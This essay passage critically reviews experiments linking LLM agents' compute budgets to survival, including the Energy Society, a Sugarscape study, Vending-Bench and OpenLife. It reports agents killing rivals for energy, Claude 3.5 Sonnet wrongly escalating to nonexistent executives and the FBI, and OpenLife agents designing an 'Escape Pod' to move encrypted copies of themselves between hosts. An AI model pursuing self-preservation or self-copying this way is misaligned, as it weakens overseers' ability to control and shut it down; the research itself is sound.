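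If that is right, tying an agent's computation to its survival should turn its token budget from a ration into a need. But an animal uses food to rebuild its body as well as to fuel its behaviour. *Self-Concern Across Scales* lists a controlled exchange of energy with the surroundings as one precondition for a living thing's concern for itself, and specifies that this exchange serves metabolism, which both stores and releases energy. An agent's earnings might only keep it running, without rebuilding anything.

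### A price on every token

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, built an economy of five agents. Each runs on a different open model with 4 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Every agent starts with a reserve of energy, which is a number the program tracks. A simulation lasts up to 30 rounds, each representing a day.

Each day the program offers twelve multiple-choice exam questions as jobs. A correct answer earns 200 energy for an easy question, 500 for a medium one and 800 for a hard one. A wrong answer earns nothing, and agents that answer the same question correctly split the reward. The agents first recommend actions to one another, then each decides whether to attempt a question, donate energy or stay idle.

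The program charges for every token an agent generates, including its reasoning:

C = k · T · S^α

Each call to the model uses C = k × T × S^α energy, where T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. In the main experiment k is 0.015 and α is 0.5, so the energy used per token rises with the square root of the model's size. A 4-billion-parameter model uses 0.015 × 2,000 × 2 = 60 energy to generate 2,000 tokens, and a 9-billion-parameter model uses 0.015 × 2,000 × 3 = 90. An agent that stays idle for a day loses 10 energy, plus whatever it used in deciding to be idle. The program deactivates an agent whose energy reaches zero, and only a donation from another agent can reactivate it.

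Hansen and colleagues ran each version of the experiment five times, using the same five random seeds so that the jobs were comparable. They told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's total energy. In the table, efficiency is the energy an agent earned from jobs divided by the energy it spent, so an agent below 1 was running down its reserve.

| Model | Size | Days active (own energy) | Efficiency (own energy) | Days active (group energy) | Efficiency (group energy) |
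|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 4 | 30.0 | 1.39 | 23.8 | 0.71 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 1.13 | 30.0 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 | 30.0 | 1.42 | 28.8 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 14.0 | 0.55 | 19.2 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 | 5.2 | 0.38 | 10.4 | 0.36 |

When the agents worked for themselves, the three small models lasted all 30 days in every run. The two larger ones never did, because they used too much energy. Qwen3.5-9B used an average of 451 energy a day, more than twice the reward for an easy question, and would have had to answer nine in ten medium questions correctly to break even. Gemma used 127 a day and needed to answer about one in four correctly.

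No agent donated anything under that instruction. When the goal was the group's total energy, Gemma used 29% of its actions to donate. Across the five runs, the two larger models received 59 donations, and no other agent received more than three. No agent earned as much energy as it used. The donations kept the larger models going for longer, but Gemma ran out of energy in two of the five runs and Qwen3.5-4B in one.

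One sentence in the agents' instructions determined whether they gave away what they needed to keep running. The same instructions told them that their primary motivation was survival, in the sense of staying active. The experiment therefore can't show that scarcity produces a drive to survive, and Hansen and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say in a footnote that they use "survival" as an analogy and don't mean to imply that the agents are living organisms.

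### Paying three times as much for the same thinking

The agents knew how much energy they were charged per token, so a functionalist would expect a higher charge to make them think more briefly. This can be checked using a variation of the experiment in which Hansen and colleagues set α to 0, which charged every model 15 energy per 1,000 tokens. That halved the rate for the small models and cut it by two thirds for the largest. Dividing each agent's average daily energy use by its rate gives a rough estimate of how many tokens it used. The estimates below are for agents that worked for themselves, and they ignore the small charge for idling.

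| Model | Price per 1,000 tokens, main experiment | Tokens a day at that price | Tokens a day at the flat price of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30 | 4,200 | 4,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30 | 3,500 | 3,700 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30 | 4,700 | 4,700 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42 | 7,800 | 7,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 45 | 10,000 | 10,200 |

Qwen3.5-9B used about 10,000 tokens a day whether every thousand tokens consumed 45 units of energy or 15, even though it ran out of energy within a week at the higher rate and lasted to the end at the lower one. Hard questions made up 38% of the agents' attempts at both rates. These results count against the view that any binding resource constraint will organise thinking as hunger does, although they come from only five runs with small models.

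The agents did adjust in other ways. The two larger models chose to stay idle in 10% and 14% of their decisions in the main experiment, but never at the flat price, when energy was plentiful. When Hansen and colleagues deleted the agents' memory of earlier days, the share of hard questions rose to 57%, apparently because the agents no longer saw how often they had failed.

The agents also couldn't control all of their spending, because the program makes every agent take part in a discussion each morning. They couldn't skip it to save tokens, as a hungry animal might lie down to save energy. Without the discussion, Qwen3.5-9B stayed active for an average of 15.6 days instead of 5.2.

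### A charge that someone could waive

Unlike agents with ordinary task budgets, an agent in the Energy Society uses at least 10 energy a day even when it does nothing, so a reserve of 300 lasts at most 30 days. Some allowance would therefore be too small for the agent whatever anyone wanted from it. By this test, which a wolf passes and a customer-support agent fails, the Energy Society's agents seem to have a need.

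However, the daily charge is more like rent than food, because it can be waived without harming the agents. If Hansen and colleagues deleted the line of code that subtracts 10, every agent would work as before and keep the energy. Nobody can waive the wolf's need for meat, because its body uses the meat to stay alive. The test should therefore also require that the minimum come from what keeps the system in existence, not from a rule that somebody could suspend.

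The agents' simulated energy does not power the models. All five ran on the researchers' own hardware, which drew electricity regardless of the balance in the simulation. An agent's earnings only determined whether the program kept calling the model. When the balance reached zero, the calls stopped and the model's file stayed unchanged. Because nothing decays during the pause, an agent that receives a donation can take up its next job at once, whereas food cannot revive an animal that has starved to death.

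### Where the will to survive comes from

An agent might still come to value its own survival without anyone telling it to. Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, using a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s program in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. They gave eight commercial models a description of the world and a list of possible actions, but no goal.

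Moving one square uses 2 energy, staying put uses 1, and landing on an energy source gains 50. An agent can also share energy, or kill another agent and take its energy. Actions and messages use energy but tokens do not, so an agent can deliberate longer without using more energy. The experiment therefore provides evidence on whether scarcity brings out survival behaviour, but not on whether it makes agents think less.

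In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 energy each and no energy sources in the world. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, and killing the other immediately could give it about 20 more. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. These percentages are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests about six trials per model.

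Masumori and Ikegami then added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game," and GPT-4o's attacks fell from 83% of trials to 17%. The researchers take this as a sign that its earlier aggression expressed a survival instinct rather than strategic play. The opposite conclusion is at least as plausible. A survival instinct should have persisted, because both agents still had 20 energy and no way to get more, and only the description of their situation had changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often with the sentence as without it, but six trials per model are too few to draw much from the differences between models.

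Masumori and Ikegami gave agents no goal of survival, but did tell them that an agent whose energy drops below zero will "die". They found that agents behaved similarly when the instructions said "attack" instead of "attack and kill", but they kept the word "die" in both versions. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with neutral wording, telling agents only that an agent at zero energy receives no more turns.

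In another test, the researchers told the agents to fetch treasure within 20 steps. Seven of the eight models always complied when the route was safe, but three of those seven complied only a third of the time when it led through poison that would kill the agent "soon". Turning back may have shown a better understanding of the task rather than self-preservation overriding it, because an agent that dies on the way doesn't deliver the treasure. The models that always entered the poison got an average of about 7 squares north, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route to the same place, so most of them probably never arrived.

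Masumori and Ikegami attribute this behavior to training on people's writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. If they are right, the models have learned how creatures with needs behave, which they could do without having any needs. Some evidence for this comes from the Energy Society, where agents could spend 10 energy to make a job worthless for everyone. Only one model did so, four times in total. Readiness to harm a rival seems to depend on the model and the wording at least as much as on how close an agent is to running out of energy.

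Agents in the Sugarscape world use energy to move, send messages and reproduce. An agent with 150 energy can create another, much as a creature in Tierra uses processor time to copy itself. But no agent has a part that wears out and that it could use energy to replace.

### A model that reads its own meter

In these simulations, a prompt at the start of each turn states the agent's balance. In the preprint *Metabolic Self-Organization*, which has not been peer reviewed, Li connects the balance more closely to the model's work. Li gives the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B a finite energy budget that falls as the model generates tokens, and feeds information about the remaining energy back into its input. Li calls this interoceptive feedback, after people's sense of the state of their own bodies.

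The model lasted more than 31 steps with the feedback and about 20 without it. If both versions started with the same budget and nothing refilled it, the model with feedback spent about a third less per step. Removing the feedback caused a collapse within 13 steps. Li concludes that a "functional self-boundary" emerged spontaneously and that existential vulnerability can produce agency.

The ablation is good evidence that the feedback mattered, but it doesn't show whether the model used the information or merely reacted to the extra text. A warning about energy might lead a model to use less of it even if the figure were wrong. Ruling this out would require comparing true readings with plausible ones unrelated to the real balance. Li did compare two kinds of random disturbance, and the model lasted 20.5 steps when each value drifted from the one before and 8.6 when the values were independent.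 The difference is far too large to be chance, but it shows only that the system, like most feedback systems, copes better with gradual disturbances than with abrupt ones.

Another of Li's findings counts against the comparison with hunger. The energy deducted from the model's reserve depended on a stand-in for free energy, the quantity from information theory that organisms are said to minimise. This stand-in varied with the remaining energy at a slope of 0.0043 without feedback but only 0.0004 with it, which Li describes as constant frugality. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, by contrast, a meal is worth more to an animal the further the animal is from its set point. A model that is equally frugal with a full reserve and an empty one doesn't behave as though it were hungry, and might be closer to a person who saves money because they were told to, whatever their bank balance.

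Li also says that the resulting agency is grounded in "thermodynamic reality", but *Making the Thermodynamic Cost of Active Inference Explicit* (Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith, 2024) distinguishes two meanings of "energy" that are relevant here. One is the electrical or chemical energy that a system uses. The other is variational free energy, a statistical upper limit on how surprising the system's observations are. The two are related because processing information takes physical energy, but a model could use about the same electricity to produce a very surprising sentence as a very predictable one of the same length. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* adds that living systems, unlike most artifacts, have to work within a limited supply of physical energy. Li's budget imposes a statistical limit on a machine whose physical energy supply is secure.

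*Energentic Intelligence* (2025) describes agents with something closer to a physical need. The agents, which so far exist only in simulation, try to keep working by harvesting energy and regulating their own temperature. If somebody built one, overheating could permanently damage its processor, whatever rules its programmer had set. The agent would have a bodily condition to maintain, though it would still depend on someone else to replace a damaged chip.

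### Why enactivists distrust free energy

Li's claim about a self-boundary belongs to a wider attempt to explain life and agency through the free energy principle. Its originator, the neuroscientist Karl Friston, argued in 2013 that a certain kind of random system will appear to maintain its own integrity if it settles into a steady state and has a Markov blanket. In a steady state, the probability of finding the system in any given configuration no longer changes. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that stands between the system's inside and its outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can learn nothing more about the outside from the inside. Friston linked this apparent self-maintenance to autopoiesis, or self-production.

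In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) reject the link between autopoiesis and Friston's theory. They point out that autopoiesis has an exact definition, whereas Friston relies on a looser analogy between systems that conserve something. A Markov blanket is a statistical separation between variables, and a system may have several, but a cell's membrane is a structure that the cell's own chemistry makes.

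They see a forerunner of Friston's argument in the work of the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. In 1962 Ashby proposed letting a large system run until it reached equilibrium, then splitting it in two and calling one part the organism and the other the environment. The "organism" would be remarkably good at surviving disturbances from the "environment". But an observer chose the boundary between them, whereas enactivists hold that a living thing creates its own.

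Di Paolo and colleagues' deeper objection is that a theory of steady states can't accommodate an organism's history. Over its life, an organism changes the ways it can act and be affected, and even the laws that describe its behaviour. A child who learns to read, for example, acquires new sensitivities, which make further changes possible. In a steady state, by definition, the overall pattern stays the same. They add that they haven't proved that the principle could never be extended to meet this objection, and they accept that its techniques are useful in particular cases.

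All of this counts against reading Li's result as the emergence of an agent. A program fixed the boundary between the model and its meter before the experiment began, and the model did nothing to produce it. Li's "functional boundary" might be a real statistical pattern in the model's behaviour without being anything like a membrane. And 31 steps with the same model and meter do not amount to a history in the enactivist sense.

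But the critique targets a theory, and Li's experiment could succeed even if that theory is wrong. Li used free energy to set how much each token draws from the energy supply, and another measure might have worked as well. The more direct reason for doubt is that Li's results concern how long a finite supply lasts. Making the supply last longer doesn't rebuild any part of the model, whose weights are the same after the energy runs out as they were at the start.

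### Keeping a business solvent

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models try to earn money by running a simulated vending machine. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and sends a sub-agent to fill the machine. It starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. A run lasts for 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

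Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who did the task once. Four of the nine models finished with less than $500 on average. The models date from early 2025, and later ones are far more capable.

An agent could go bankrupt only by spending its money badly. Even in the longest run, which lasted 222 days, an agent that did nothing would have paid $444 in fees and had $56 left.

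Even so, some agents acted as if they were close to ruin. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived, and wrongly concluded after ten days without a sale that the business had failed. It sent urgent messages to executives who did not exist, announced that it was closing the business, and tried to contact the FBI when the $2 fee kept leaving its account. Yet none of Sonnet's runs ended with a net worth below $476, so the business still had nearly all the wealth it started with. Its alarm came from misreading a rule, much as Devin took shortcuts because it misjudged its context window.

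The $2 fee is for the vending machine. A typical run also uses about 25 million tokens, but Backlund and Petersson do not include them among the costs they list for the agent, so someone else pays for them whether the agent goes bankrupt or gets rich. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million, the tokens would cost $125. If the dollars were real, Sonnet's average gain of about $1,700 would cover that many times over, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain of $94 would not.

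According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the harder successor to Vending-Bench covers a full simulated year with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds, and scores a model by its final bank balance. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a version called Arena, in which several agents compete, each running one machine. It also observes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. A large balance is evidence that a model can run a business over many months, but not that it needs the money.

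### Paying for inference with real money

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has also put agents in charge of real vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, in the offices of AI companies and related firms. The agents choose the stock, prices and suppliers, and can pay Andon Labs a fee to restock the machines. The agents spend their revenue on snacks and human labour.

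*OpenLife* comes closer to an agent that pays for its own computation. Atsushi Masumori, who had led the Sugarscape study, and his colleagues released six agents onto the internet in spring 2026 for about twelve weeks. The agents had memories, payment tools and accounts on public websites. Every call to a language model reduced an agent's budget, and an empty budget counted as death.

A language model does nothing until something calls it, as Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues (2024) note in *From Text to Life*, so OpenLife's software wakes each agent on a schedule. At first it did so every five minutes. One agent, sami, spent most of its daily budget on being woken at night and going back to sleep, at a few cents each time. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents choose it. Like a bacterium, an agent uses resources just to keep running, and it can reduce that use, as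 *E. coli* lowers its maintenance rate. But an agent that never woke would spend nothing and lose nothing, whereas *E. coli* eventually falls apart if it stops using energy altogether.

Under the original rules, the agents had a fixed balance of $600 to live on. None of them earned enough to keep going. The researchers blame both the agents' design and the internet, where software has almost no way to earn because so many services require a phone number or proof that the user is human. From 9 May the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day, suspending the rule that an empty budget means death, and the agents carried on.

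In mid-June, sami earned the project's first independent income when a stranger paid $5 for a short book of its essays, which it had compiled and put on sale six days earlier. That is a third of one day's basic income. The researchers sensibly conclude from this gap that a model can be good at solving problems people give it and much worse at finding the problems it would have to solve to support itself.

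The agents' unprompted activity rose steeply after the researchers changed their instructions in late April. The software OpenLife runs on normally instructs agents to have no independent goals and not to pursue self-preservation. The researchers removed that clause and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents could also read about the project online. The researchers acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate behaviour that emerged on its own from the effect of this new description.

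Of all these systems, OpenLife has the strongest case that an agent's earnings help to rebuild it. Its tokens run background processes that sort and prune the agent's memories and draw lessons from them. The agent uses the results to rewrite the files that define its identity and guide its actions, which shapes what it does the next time it wakes. An agent that earned its budget would therefore be using part of it to rebuild itself. In the Energy Society, by contrast, tokens are used for discussion and exam questions.

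Sami's maintenance work does not hold off any decay. If its money ran out, its memories and files would stay on disk unchanged. The maintenance changes sami and may improve it, but sami would not deteriorate without it, so the work is more like study than the repair of a membrane. Nave's closure of constraints would also require the agent to renew the structures that process the tokens, but the agents' models belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI or, in one case, sit in a file on a local machine. The researchers do not claim closure or autopoiesis. The agents have also designed an "Escape Pod" procedure for when an agent's host machine dies. Once the other agents agree that the machine has died, an encrypted copy of the agent may move elsewhere. This protects against the loss of a machine, which a full budget would not prevent.
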